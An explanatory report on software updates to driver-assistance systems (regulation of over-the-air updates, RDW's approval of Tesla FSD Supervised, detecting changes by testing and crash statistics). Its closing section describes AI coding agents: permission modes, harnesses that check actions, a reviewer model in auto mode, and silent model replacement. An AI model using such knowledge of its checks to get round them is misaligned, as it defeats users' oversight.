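5. **Check the cars.** The maker compares the update with the last known hardware and software of each car that is due to receive it.
6. **Inform the owner.** Before installation, the owner must be able to find out what the update is for, what it changes, and how long it will take.
7. **Install the software safely.** The car needs enough power to finish the installation or recover from a failed one. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

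The authority can decide at step 4 that the changed car still meets the requirements, or it can ask for a new test report. Under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, the authority revises an approval if the documents have changed but no new tests are needed. It extends the approval if it needs further tests or if the information on the certificate has changed. A large enough change requires a new approval. For the later braking, the authority would probably want a new test of the car approaching slower traffic, so the likely result is an extension and a new R171SWIN.

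Step 6 goes further than American practice. Regulation 156 requires makers to tell users about any changes to the vehicle's functions, whereas Tesla's release notes could leave out the 2025 change to FSD's driver monitoring. But the regulation doesn't set a level of detail, so a note such as "improved driver monitoring" might be enough, though it would tell the driver very little.

### The maker makes the first judgment

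The process is weakest at step 2. The approval documents might give a range of following distances, and the updated car's later braking might stay just within it. The maker could honestly conclude that the original tests still cover the car, record that conclusion, keep the same R171SWIN and send the update. An inspector who compared the identifier before and after the update would see no difference, but the driver would still be surprised the first morning after it.

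American makers have similar discretion when they decide whether old software had a safety defect. But a maker under Regulation 156 has to document every update, including those it considers irrelevant to the approval, and show the documents to the authority on request. These records help if something goes wrong later, but they are less useful for catching problems early, because the authority has to ask for the right document. RDW alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, so its staff can't be reading the file on every update.

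Step 2 also suits older kinds of software better than newer ones. Engineers who edit one hand-written rule can often tell which tests it affects. But retraining a neural network, like those FSD now uses, can change how the car behaves in situations that nobody meant to alter. On a strict reading, the old test results might stop covering the car with every release, while a loose reading would treat each retrained version as the same system doing the same job. A maker has an obvious reason to prefer the loose reading, and the authority may not learn which one the maker chose.

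### Proposals to change the identifier rules

UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) would add rules on software identifiers and updates to 13 regulations, including those on steering, emergency braking, Level 2 features and automated lane keeping. Makers would have to tell the testing body which hardware and software influence a system's performance, and this information would be attached to the test reports. The approval form would also record the identifier and whether the car stores it. These records would make it easier to establish later which software produced a given test result.

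The proposal also covers cars that stay on the road long after the rules or the hardware have changed. A maker may need one version of its software for new cars, which must meet a stricter regulation, and another for cars it sold five years ago. It could apply for a separate approval for each, and the authority would avoid repeating tests where possible. A maker that kept obtaining extensions for cars already in use would not count as having ended production, even if the last car had left the factory years before.

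UNECE's working party on automated and connected vehicles discussed the proposal and some amendments to it in September 2026. It asked for the amendments to be reissued as an official document for its next session. It did not adopt the proposal at that meeting, though it did adopt a change to the cybersecurity regulation.

A separate paper, UNECE's *UN R156*, covers the 01 series, the newer version of Regulation 156. On the paper's reading, a maker that updates cars already registered needs an identifier for every approval it assesses in the process, unless it plans no updates for that system. The paper also proposes dropping the duty to declare software versions each time they change, since makers would already declare them under each regulation. This would reduce paperwork, but for cars that don't store an identifier, the repeated declaration is one of the few ways an authority learns of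 an update that the maker thinks the authority doesn't need to know about.

### The Dutch approval of FSD Supervised

The Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on April 10, 2026, under UN Regulation 171, whose term for Level 2 features is "driver control assistance systems". Other EU countries could recognize the approval but didn't have to, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). By April 13, RDW had told the European Commission that it would seek approval for the whole EU, Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026).

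FSD Supervised doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the approval relies on Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology that offers an equivalent level of safety. Ford had already used the same article for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but Tesla's exemption covers much more. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, told RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond even the next planned version of Regulation 171.

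For an exemption like this, the authority has to judge whether a feature is as safe as one that follows the rules, rather than simply check it against a list of requirements, so its decision depends heavily on the evidence. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, reports more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. It compared the Tesla test cars that had the feature with recent models that didn't. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

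This is far more than any American authority does before a release, but outsiders can't check RDW's work because Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). RDW says makers share commercially sensitive information during approval, which limits what it can publish.

The secrecy became a political problem in June, when Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety figures that independent researchers considered misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the responsible minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW answered that it doesn't rely solely on what a maker tells it. In April, RDW had said that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, it said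 only that the system was "at least as safe" as the others, which is closer to what Article 39 requires.

RDW still supervises the feature now that it is in use. For now, Tesla must report on it every month, although the law requires only annual reports. Monthly reports make sense for software that changes often, because an annual report could combine many versions. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", though that means little without a comparable figure for other cars. At the start of December, RDW had still recorded no incident that required intervention, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026).

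RDW has warned that the American and European versions are not comparable, and they differ in their menu options as well as in how they drive. Tesla lets American owners choose driving modes from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", but doesn't offer these modes in Europe.

### How RDW handled a later version

RDW originally approved software version 2026.3.6, according to *The Netherlands Becomes First European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). Tesla later changed the feature, mainly because of an argument about speed.

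The version that Dutch drivers received in April had a "Speed Offset" setting that let them choose how far the car could exceed the speed limit, up to 50%. On April 30, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee that would vote on the system and recommended rejecting it unless Tesla removed this ability. The agency argued that letting automated systems systematically break speed limits could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* reports that Estonia shared the worry about speeding but approved the system because the driver has ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority also stressed the driver's responsibility.

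Estonia's argument explains who should pay the speeding fine. It doesn't explain why an authority should approve software with a setting for speeding.

Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW announced on November 3 that it had approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the offset returns to zero each time the car starts and that other speed-related functions are off by default. The new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, appears on the screen and in the manual. Jakobi also lists earlier attention warnings and a requirement to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometers per hour.

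RDW says in its *News* that it "assessed and approved" the changes. According to IT之家, RDW found that the changes would not make the system work or drive worse, or have unexpected effects. It concluded that the original approval still applied and did not need amending, and it informed nine other EU countries that had adopted the approval.

In this case, an outside body examined the new version before drivers received it, as prior approval is supposed to ensure. But because RDW didn't extend the approval, Regulation 156 wouldn't oblige Tesla to change the R171SWIN, if it uses one for this feature. A car that can exceed the limit by half could therefore have the same identifier as one that can exceed it by a tenth, and an inspector would have to look up the software version to tell them apart.

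### The EU vote

EU-wide approval requires votes in favor from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. They vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where national officials decide on proposals from the Commission.

*Sweden signals it will vote yes on EU-wide FSD Supervised approval* (Alvarez, 2026) reported in early September that the committee would vote on Tesla's system on October 6. Sweden's infrastructure minister had just said that the government wanted an EU-wide approval, provided that evaluations showed the system to be safe. But by the end of the month, the agenda contained only 25 minutes of further discussion, according to *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026), and the committee did not vote on October 6. That day, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, came out in favor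 of a quick EU-wide approval. Speeding was one of the main obstacles, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Tesla and Bilger's ministry had agreed in September on a 10% margin.

The next meeting moved from December 1 to December 7 and then to December 15. According to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026), the meeting's draft agenda is the first to list a possible vote.

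In November, Italy became the twelfth country to recognize the Dutch approval, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026). France's transport minister said on December 4 that France would vote in favor (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France had been one of the most vocal critics of the system's speeding and driver monitoring, and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the rollout on French roads.

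The vote could still be close. The 12 countries have about 29% of the EU's population. Adding Germany and France brings the total to 14 countries and about 62%, which is short of both the number of countries and the share of population required. Recognizing the Dutch approval doesn't commit a country to voting yes, and Estonia hadn't decided how it would vote when it recognized the approval.

The member states will also vote on something different from what RDW approved in April. According to Jakobi, the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on November 10, and the Commission has written that everyone involved agrees further technical changes are needed before an EU-wide release.

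If the committee rejects the proposal, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and the national approvals based on it will end too. Tesla would then presumably have to switch off the feature, which it could do with an update, in cars whose owners have been using it since the spring.

### A faster Drive Pilot in Germany

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature for German motorways, shows how prior approval works when an update clearly goes beyond the existing approval. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, first approved it in December 2021 for speeds of up to 60 kilometers per hour, which was then the maximum under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. UNECE later raised the maximum to 130.

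In September 2024, Mercedes announced a version of Drive Pilot that could drive at up to 95 kilometers per hour in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The company said it expected the KBA's approval by the end of the year, and it received that approval in December. Mercedes began offering the faster version in early 2025, with a free update for customers who already had Drive Pilot.

The feature kept its name and automation level, but a car needs about 2.5 times the distance to brake from 95 km/h as from 60 km/h. At Level 3, nobody in the car has to watch the road for hazards. An independent check before release therefore matters more here than for a similar change to a Level 2 feature.

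This case was also easy to classify because the maximum speed was part of the approval, so Mercedes couldn't reasonably have decided that raising it from 60 to 95 made no difference. Makers have much more room for judgment when an update changes something the approval describes loosely, such as how late the car brakes.

### China's filing system

China requires makers to tell the authorities even about updates that don't need approval. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a joint notice on the approval, recall and updating of connected cars. It requires a maker to file an OTA update with the authorities before sending it. If the update changes technical parameters covered by the car's approval, the maker must first get the approval changed. The ministry ruled in 2021 that makers may not add or update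 automated driving functions over the air without its approval. An update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall, as it does in the United States.

The ministry became stricter after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in March 2025, killing three people. The car's driver assistance had been on until shortly before the impact. In April, the ministry called in carmakers and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly before release, update it less often, and stop using customers as testers.

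China also has a mandatory standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, which resembles Regulation 156. It requires a management system for updates, identification of the software, information for users and safe installation. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to existing types from January 2028.

The filing rule partly fixes the weakness of Regulation 156, because the authorities hear about an update even if the maker thinks the approval still covers it. But they still depend on the maker's description of what the update does, and a regulator that receives thousands of filings may check only that each form is complete.

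Tesla began sending its assisted driving software to some cars in China on December 4, 2026, after long regulatory delays, according to Claims Journal.

### What prior review prevents and what it delays

The best argument for prior review is that some updates are bad ideas even when they work as intended. For example, a European authority would probably have refused to approve Tesla's rolling-stop function because it was designed to break a traffic law.

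The 50% speed offset makes this less certain, since RDW approved it. The objections came from other countries, which had to decide whether to accept RDW's judgment for their own roads. That is a good reason to have more than one authority review such a feature. The case also shows how much influence a regulator has while the maker is waiting for permission, since Tesla lowered the speed margin, tightened driver monitoring and changed the product's name before the EU vote.

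Prior approval delays the release of new software. RDW spent more than 18 months examining FSD Supervised, while American owners used one version after another. Tesla began sending version 15 to selected customers in the United States in November 2026. If FSD prevents as many crashes as Tesla claims, some European drivers were injured during the wait in crashes it would have prevented. Researchers dispute Tesla's figures, so nobody can say with much confidence how many injuries the delay caused, if any.

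Delay is harder to defend when an update makes a feature safer. RDW approved the lower speed margin about six months after Sweden's letter, while Tesla began sending out the FSD Beta remedy 40 days after NHTSA raised its concerns. But Tesla did not agree to the lower margin until September, when most of those six months had passed, so RDW's review can have taken only a small part of the time.

Prior approval can delay urgent repairs. Tesla began correcting its faulty update of October 2021 within two days, which it could hardly have done if an authority had had to test the correction first. Under Regulation 156, a maker can still act quickly in some cases. It needs no permission to release software that doesn't affect an approval or, in principle, to return to a version that the authority has already approved. The difficult case is a new correction to an approved function, such as the software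 that decides when to brake.

Approval authorities could reduce the delay by letting makers tighten a feature's limits immediately and report the change afterwards, while changes that loosen the limits wait for review. This would work well for a lower maximum speed or an earlier warning to an inattentive driver, but it would be harder to apply to braking. A car that brakes earlier is less likely to hit the vehicle in front but may be more likely to be hit from behind, so the maker and the authority could disagree about whether the update had made the feature more cautious.

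## How can drivers and regulators tell what an update has changed?

Drivers learn what an update has changed from release notes, from other owners and by driving. Regulators can learn more by testing the same car on the same maneuvers before and after the update. Crash counts would be the most convincing evidence, but they build up so slowly that a maker will usually have replaced a version before anyone can tell whether cars running it crash slightly more often than those running the previous one.

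### How drivers learn a feature's limits

When Tesla enabled Autopilot by wireless update in October 2015, some owners immediately tested how far the car would go with their hands off the wheel, according to MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015). Drivers can learn a lot in an afternoon this way, but they have to exceed each limit to find it.

Learning what a system does through months of driving isn't easy either. In *Autonomous driving systems*, Endsley (2017) recorded her experience of driving a Tesla Model S for six months. She reported mode confusion, a tendency to get distracted, and problems developing a mental model, meaning a working idea of what the system does and when it will fail. A study of one driver can't show how common these problems are, but Endsley was paying unusually close attention, so ordinary owners probably don't find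 it easier.

Experience improves drivers' understanding only up to a point. *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), from the American motoring association AAA, found that after six months, new owners understood adaptive cruise control better than drivers who had received only nominal training, but not as well as a highly trained group. Adaptive cruise control is much simpler than Autosteer, and Tesla may update Autosteer several times in six months.

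Keen owners read about updates. Dikmen (2017), in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed Tesla owners in Autopilot's early days. Of the 109 who had used Autopilot, 79% had read the release notes for the update that introduced it, and 74% had used online forums. They rarely opened the owner's manual. But about 94% of the owners surveyed rated their computer skills as above average or expert, so today's buyers probably read less. Owners also had more reason to read about the arrival of Autopilot than about a small change in braking. Dikmen asked where owners had looked for information, so the results don't show how much they understood.

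Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera's *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews, held between March and July 2024, with 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months. One said that after each update they had to "restart each trust again" by watching what the car could and couldn't do. Others noticed changes after updates, including less phantom braking, but needed time to adjust. Several used the feature only where they had found it reliable, such as on one familiar stretch of road. An update can change where the feature is reliable without the driver realizing. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because new software would have made later interviews hard to compare with earlier ones.

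Drivers can also blame an update for ordinary variation. Another of the 17 said that at a familiar intersection the car would drive the same way 98 times out of 100 and then do something different. If one of those exceptions comes just after an update, the driver will naturally suspect the new software.

Some updates need little explanation. The St. Louis American's *Understanding Your Car’s Evolving Technology* describes two University of Iowa driving-simulator studies, part of a project by Toyota's safety research center. The researchers concluded that drivers don't necessarily need education about an update to a feature like automatic emergency braking, which requires no interaction from them. The article reads like publicity for the center, but it is sensible to distinguish features that require interaction from those that don't. The Model S owner does need to know that Autosteer now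 brakes later, because the owner has to judge each time whether the car is about to slow down or has failed to detect the traffic ahead.

A car could also explain a change when the driver encounters it. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a test of a speed control that adjusted itself to drivers' interventions. The drivers' most common complaint was that it didn't communicate with them. For example, it might show a set speed of 70 kilometers per hour but drive faster or slower because of something it had learned. They would have liked an icon or a few words of explanation. *AutoPreview* (2021) presents a prototype that shows drivers what an autopilot would do before they use it. After an update, a maker could combine the two ideas by showing the owner, during a week of manual driving, where the new software would have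 braked.

### When an improvement adds risk

An update that reduces a feature's mistakes can still make the car more dangerous if drivers start missing a large enough share of those that remain. Suppose a feature makes 100 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles and the driver misses one in a hundred, so one goes uncorrected. An update then cuts the mistakes to 20, but the driver, who now seldom has to intervene, misses one in ten. Two mistakes now go uncorrected over the same distance, doubling the risk. The update would have made the driver safer only if the share they missed had risen less than fivefold.

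These numbers are invented, but drivers do seem to relax when a feature works well. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022. Forty-six described becoming complacent with Autopilot, which they had found reliable. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. FSD Beta made so many mistakes that people kept watching it, and 25 users said it increased their workload. One reported taking over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip.

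Autopilot was mainly for highways, where there is less to keep a driver alert, and people had used it for 27 months on average, compared with eight for FSD Beta. Autopilot users' complacency may therefore be due as much to the road and to habit as to the software. The interviews compare two features rather than two versions of one, so they don't show that any particular update made drivers less safe.

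In the earlier survey, 62% of Autopilot users had experienced at least one unexpected behavior, mostly involving lane detection. Dikmen anticipated the problem, suggesting that users might be learning to stay alert from these small failures. As the software improves and such failures become rarer, driver monitoring has to do more to keep drivers alert.

This kind of harm would also be slow to appear. A cautious driver may watch the car more closely in the first week after an update and only later begin to trust it too much. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same people for some time. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation as they used Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3 for a month. A similar study with an update halfway through would be useful.

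### Testing cars and versions on a track

A track test doesn't rely on drivers' impressions, but it needs many repetitions because even the same car running the same software version doesn't always behave the same way. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) rented three 2018 Model 3s in North Carolina in March 2020 and put each through four tests with the same driver. On the highway, the driver kept his hands off the wheel until the car prompted him to put them back. On a closed track, the cars approached a mock construction site, drifted toward the edge of the road on cruise control, and went around sharp curves with no lane markings.

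| Test | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: hands-off periods that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Construction site: runs in which the car avoided the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Drifting out of the lane: runs with no warning and no steering help | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curves: distance into the bend before the first alert | 191–382 m | 13–382 m | 186–380 m |

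Car 2 did much worse than the others, although it had the newest software and the most advanced computer. It had received an update the evening before testing began. On the highway it swung from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strips.

Bauchwitz and Cummings argue that wireless updates may introduce hidden faults, but their tests can't establish that an update did so here. Car 2 also had a different computer and all-wheel drive. The researchers had just fast-charged it, and its owner had noticed similar trouble with earlier software versions in the first hour or two after fast charging. The record of software versions is also uncertain, because the text lists one release for Car 3 throughout, while a table in the appendix appears to list two others.

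The curve test shows why comparing software versions takes more than one run of each. On the same track, Car 2 gave its first alert after 13 to 52 meters in five runs and after about 380 meters in the other five. An inspector who made one run before an update and one after it could easily conclude that the new software was far more or far less cautious when nothing had changed.

Other tests found more consistency. Harrington and Nagarajan (2025), in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, drove five Model 3s toward stationary targets in 148 tests across four calendar years. The collision warnings were consistent across all software versions, even though Tesla switched during that time from a system that used radar to one that relied on cameras. This is good evidence that a maker can rebuild the software while preserving a particular behavior. But warning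 of a stationary object straight ahead is a narrow task, and the 148 tests were spread across seven speeds, several kinds of target, and both day and night, so each combination can't have been repeated many times.

The best test would run one car on one track many times with each version, changing only the software. Tesla owners can't restore an earlier version, so an independent tester would have to finish the first set of runs before installing the update, or get Tesla's help.

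### What a maker can check before release

A maker can test an update far more than an outsider can. With modern driving software it has to test, because engineers can't see what has changed by reading the software. In hand-written code, a reviewer could spot a line that cut the wait at a stop sign from three seconds to one.

A neural network's behavior depends on a huge number of numerical values, called weights, rather than on individual lines of code. Training adjusts these weights together to fit a set of examples. If engineers add videos of smoother braking and retrain the network, a large share of the weights may shift slightly. Someone comparing the old and new files can see that the weights differ, but can't tell from this whether the car now brakes later behind a truck. The ordinary code around the network may be identical, and the new training videos show only what the engineers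 were trying to change.

Makers have to compare how the old and new versions behave. In regression testing, they rerun situations that the old version handled well. They need to examine individual failures as well as the total score. If the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 situations and the new one passes 9,920, the update may have fixed 70 failures and introduced 50 others. Drivers have had no reason to watch for those 50 failures, because the old version handled those situations correctly.

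Simulation lets engineers try thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous for a public road. But the recordings it uses show only what happened when the old version was driving. If the new version brakes later, the simulator has to estimate what the cameras would have seen and how the driver behind would have reacted. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) proposes simulating a vehicle update with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the update, and gradually building trust in the update before it controls critical driving functions.

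In shadow running, the new version receives live images in a real car but doesn't control anything. Engineers can see where it would have acted differently from the driver or the old version. This puts nobody at risk, but it doesn't show how a different choice would have turned out, or how drivers would behave once they got used to the new version.

A staged release shows what an update has changed, because some customers drive with the new version before the rest. It is also a good experiment if the maker picks the first cars at random. If the maker starts with owners who have asked for early updates, the release may compare enthusiasts with everyone else.

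All these methods depend on the maker's records. During its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA asked Tesla and other makers how they validate changes to their systems, but it didn't describe their answers when it closed the case.

### What zero incidents can prove

RDW reports that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas drove 24 million kilometers with no "relevant incidents", which puts a likely upper limit on the true rate of such incidents.

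If incidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per kilometer, the chance of seeing none in *d* kilometers is *e*^(−*rd*). This chance falls to 5% when *rd* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore three divided by the distance:

3 ÷ 24,000,000 km = 1 incident per 8,000,000 km

The true rate could be far lower, but the record can't rule out one incident per 8 million kilometers with more than 95% confidence.

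Whether that is reassuring depends on what counts as a relevant incident, which RDW's statement didn't define. The result would be excellent if relevant incidents included scraped bumpers, but weak if they included only deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an analysis by the car-search company iSeeCars, which put Teslas from model years 2018 to 2022 at 5.6 fatal crashes per billion miles in the United States, or about one per 290 million kilometers. If FSD Supervised had that same rate, it would have a 92% chance of covering 24 million kilometers without a fatal crash.

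The calculation also assumes that the software stayed the same, and RDW didn't say which versions the cars were running. If three versions had each covered a third of the distance, the bound for each would be one incident per 2.7 million kilometers. Combining their distances gives a stronger result only if we assume the versions were equally safe, which is what a regulator wants to find out. A driver was also supervising throughout, so the figure applies to the driver and the software together.

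### How many crashes reveal a worse version

A regulator may want to know whether a new version crashes 20% more often than the old one. If the old version has 100 crashes, a new version with that higher rate should have about 120 over the same distance. But crash counts vary by chance, and the difference between the two typically varies by the square root of their sum, or about 15, so a gap of 20 could easily be luck.

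A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The expected gap then has to be about 2.8 times the random variation. If *N* is the number of crashes on the old version, this gives:

0.2*N* = 2.8 × √(2.2*N*), so *N* ≈ 430

The regulator would need about 430 crashes on the old version and 520 on the new one, and would still miss the rise one time in five. NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot covered 956 crashes, nearly the same total, but they occurred over more than five years and involved many versions.

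At the iSeeCars fatal crash rate, each version would have to be driven about 77 billion miles to produce 430 fatal crashes. Mukherjee and colleagues put the total for all versions of FSD combined at just over a billion miles by around 2023–2024.

Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing versions by them takes less driving. If they happened once per 8 million kilometers, each version would need to be driven about 3.4 billion kilometers. At the pace of the first ten weeks or so in the Netherlands, the Dutch cars would take more than 25 years to cover that distance for one version. A fleet of a million cars, each driven as much as the Dutch ones, would take about a year.

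Software versions don't seem to last a year. The three Model 3s that Bauchwitz and Cummings tested over 11 days had three releases between them: 2020.4.1, 2020.8.1 and 2020.12. If the second number is the week of the year, as owners usually read it, the releases came about four weeks apart. Tesla may keep the driving software unchanged through several releases, but a year would be a long time to go without changing it.

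Crash counts are better for detecting a serious deterioration. If a new version doubled the crash rate, about 25 crashes on the old version and 50 on the new one would be enough to detect the change. At one crash per 8 million kilometers, the million-car fleet would drive far enough to produce those counts in less than a month on each version.

A regulator can also count more frequent events, such as drivers taking over at stop signs. If that happens once every 100 kilometers, 430 takeovers require only 43,000 kilometers of driving, though in practice the regulator would need more because takeovers by the same driver aren't independent. Takeovers are also harder to interpret. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, distinguish cases in which the driver ends the automation from those in which the system does. If drivers take over less often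 after an update, the car may be driving better, or the drivers may have stopped noticing its mistakes. A regulator would need to check the takeover figures against evidence of where drivers were looking.

### Which public records name the version

Published tests often name the software version. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating organization, listed the hardware and software version (2020.36.10) of the Model 3 it tested, according to the datasheet in autoevolution's *Tesla Autopilot Is Authoritarian Gets Slammed by Euro NCAP* (2020). IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, gave the Autopilot versions in its road and track tests less precisely, as 8.1 and 7.1. Either is enough for a reader to tell that the result is for old software. Recall filings also help, since makers usually name the version that contains the remedy.

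Crash data are much less helpful. NHTSA sorted the 956 Autopilot crashes it reviewed by type and period but not by software version. In its 2025 investigation of FSD, the agency had to ask Tesla for the version involved in each incident, which suggests that the reports it already had didn't reliably include that information.

Outsiders could repeat the calculations above only if the maker published the distance driven with the feature on and the number of crashes for each software version. The maker would also need to record which version was installed during each crash, because a car that is still drivable may install new software before anyone inspects it.

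## What changes when an AI agent's model is replaced under the same name and permission mode?

When a provider replaces the model inside an AI agent, the agent may choose different actions, take many more of them, and stop to ask at different points, even though the product's name and the user's settings stay the same. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can carry out multi-step tasks. Its permission mode determines which actions it may take without asking the user. Like a car's automation level, a permission mode describes the human's role, but not how well or how boldly the system does its part.

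### The parts of an agent

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are agents that write and edit software. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, changes them and runs commands until it has finished or needs an answer. Five parts determine what it does:

| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | Claude Opus 5.5 takes over from Opus 5 |
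| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything | A new instruction to write shorter answers |
| Tools | Let the model read files, edit them, run commands or search the web | The agent gains a browser |
| Harness | Supplies the tools and instructions, and enforces permissions | The user installs a new version of Claude Code |
| Permission mode | Sets which actions need the user's approval | The user stops approving each edit |

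The model can only propose actions, such as changing a line in a file. The harness checks each proposal against the user's rules and the permission mode, then carries out the action, prompts the user for approval, or blocks it. It sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step. Because the harness does the checking, a user can't change the mode in Claude Code by asking Claude in the chat.

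The harness often runs on the user's computer, while the model runs on the provider's servers. The provider can therefore change the model without installing anything on the user's machine. Tesla owners can read release notes on the car's touchscreen after an update, but an agent's user may not get a similar notice when the model changes.

### What the permission modes allow

Claude Code has six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out as follows:

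| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands, such as moving or deleting, inside the working folder |
| Plan | Reads files and explores, but normally makes no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by a second model |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
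| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Codex divides the job between two settings. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets technical limits on which files and networks the agent can reach, and the approval policy decides when it must stop and ask before crossing them. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, lists three ready-made combinations:

| Mode | What Codex does without asking the user |
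|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Reads and edits files in the current workspace and runs routine local commands |
| Auto-review | The same, but an automatic reviewer decides on requests to go further |
| Full access | Edits any file on the computer and runs commands that use the network |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends a read-only setting for folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

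Providers sometimes change the modes too. At first, developers had to enable Claude Code's auto mode themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Anthropic keeps a saved choice of another mode, though on some plans Claude Code asks once whether to switch. OpenAI has dropped Codex's "untrusted" approval policy, under which the agent asked before running any command outside a trusted set. A session that still uses the old setting stops with an error, according to Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*. The error is inconvenient, but it's better than silently giving the user a looser policy.

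Auto mode also depends on a separate reviewer that checks Claude's actions. By default, this is another model, Claude Sonnet 5, but it can also be a check on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic replaced the reviewer with a more lenient one, auto mode would allow more actions, even if the main model stayed the same.

### How a user gets a new model without choosing one

A model alias is a name that the provider can point to a new model. In Claude Code, a user can select "opus" or "sonnet" without specifying a version. An earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation listed Sonnet 4 as the model behind "sonnet". On Anthropic's own service, that alias now selects Sonnet 5.5.

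Users who never chose a model at all get the default. Anthropic's *Model configuration* records what that has meant for customers on the Max plan, among others:

| Claude Code version | Default model on the Max plan |
|---|---|
| 2.1.154 to 2.1.218 | Opus 4.8 |
| 2.1.219 to 2.1.279 | Opus 5 |
| 2.1.280 and later | Opus 5.5 |

Anthropic appears to set a model's earliest possible retirement date one year after its release, which would mean these three models were released in May, July and September 2026. A Max customer who had saved "accept edits" as the starting mode could therefore have used three models in about four months under the same product name and mode. Pro customers had a larger change with version 2.1.280, from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different, more expensive model family.

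An alias can also refer to different models on the same day. According to the same documentation, "opus" refers to Opus 5.5 for customers who connect directly to Anthropic and Opus 4.6 for those who use Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service. Two colleagues discussing "opus in accept-edits mode" may therefore be describing agents whose models are several releases apart.

A setting that names a specific model may not stay that way. Some users had selected Claude Fable 5 by its full name, and Claude Code later replaced that saved value with the alias "fable". The startup screen showed "(auto-updated)" once.

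The model can also change to an older one in the middle of a job. If safety filters flag a request to Opus 5.5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code by default reruns the request on Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back. It shows a notice, and users can choose to decide each time. But the files in a project can set off the filter on the first request, before the user has typed anything unusual, so a programmer who works on security software may use the older model far more than they realize.

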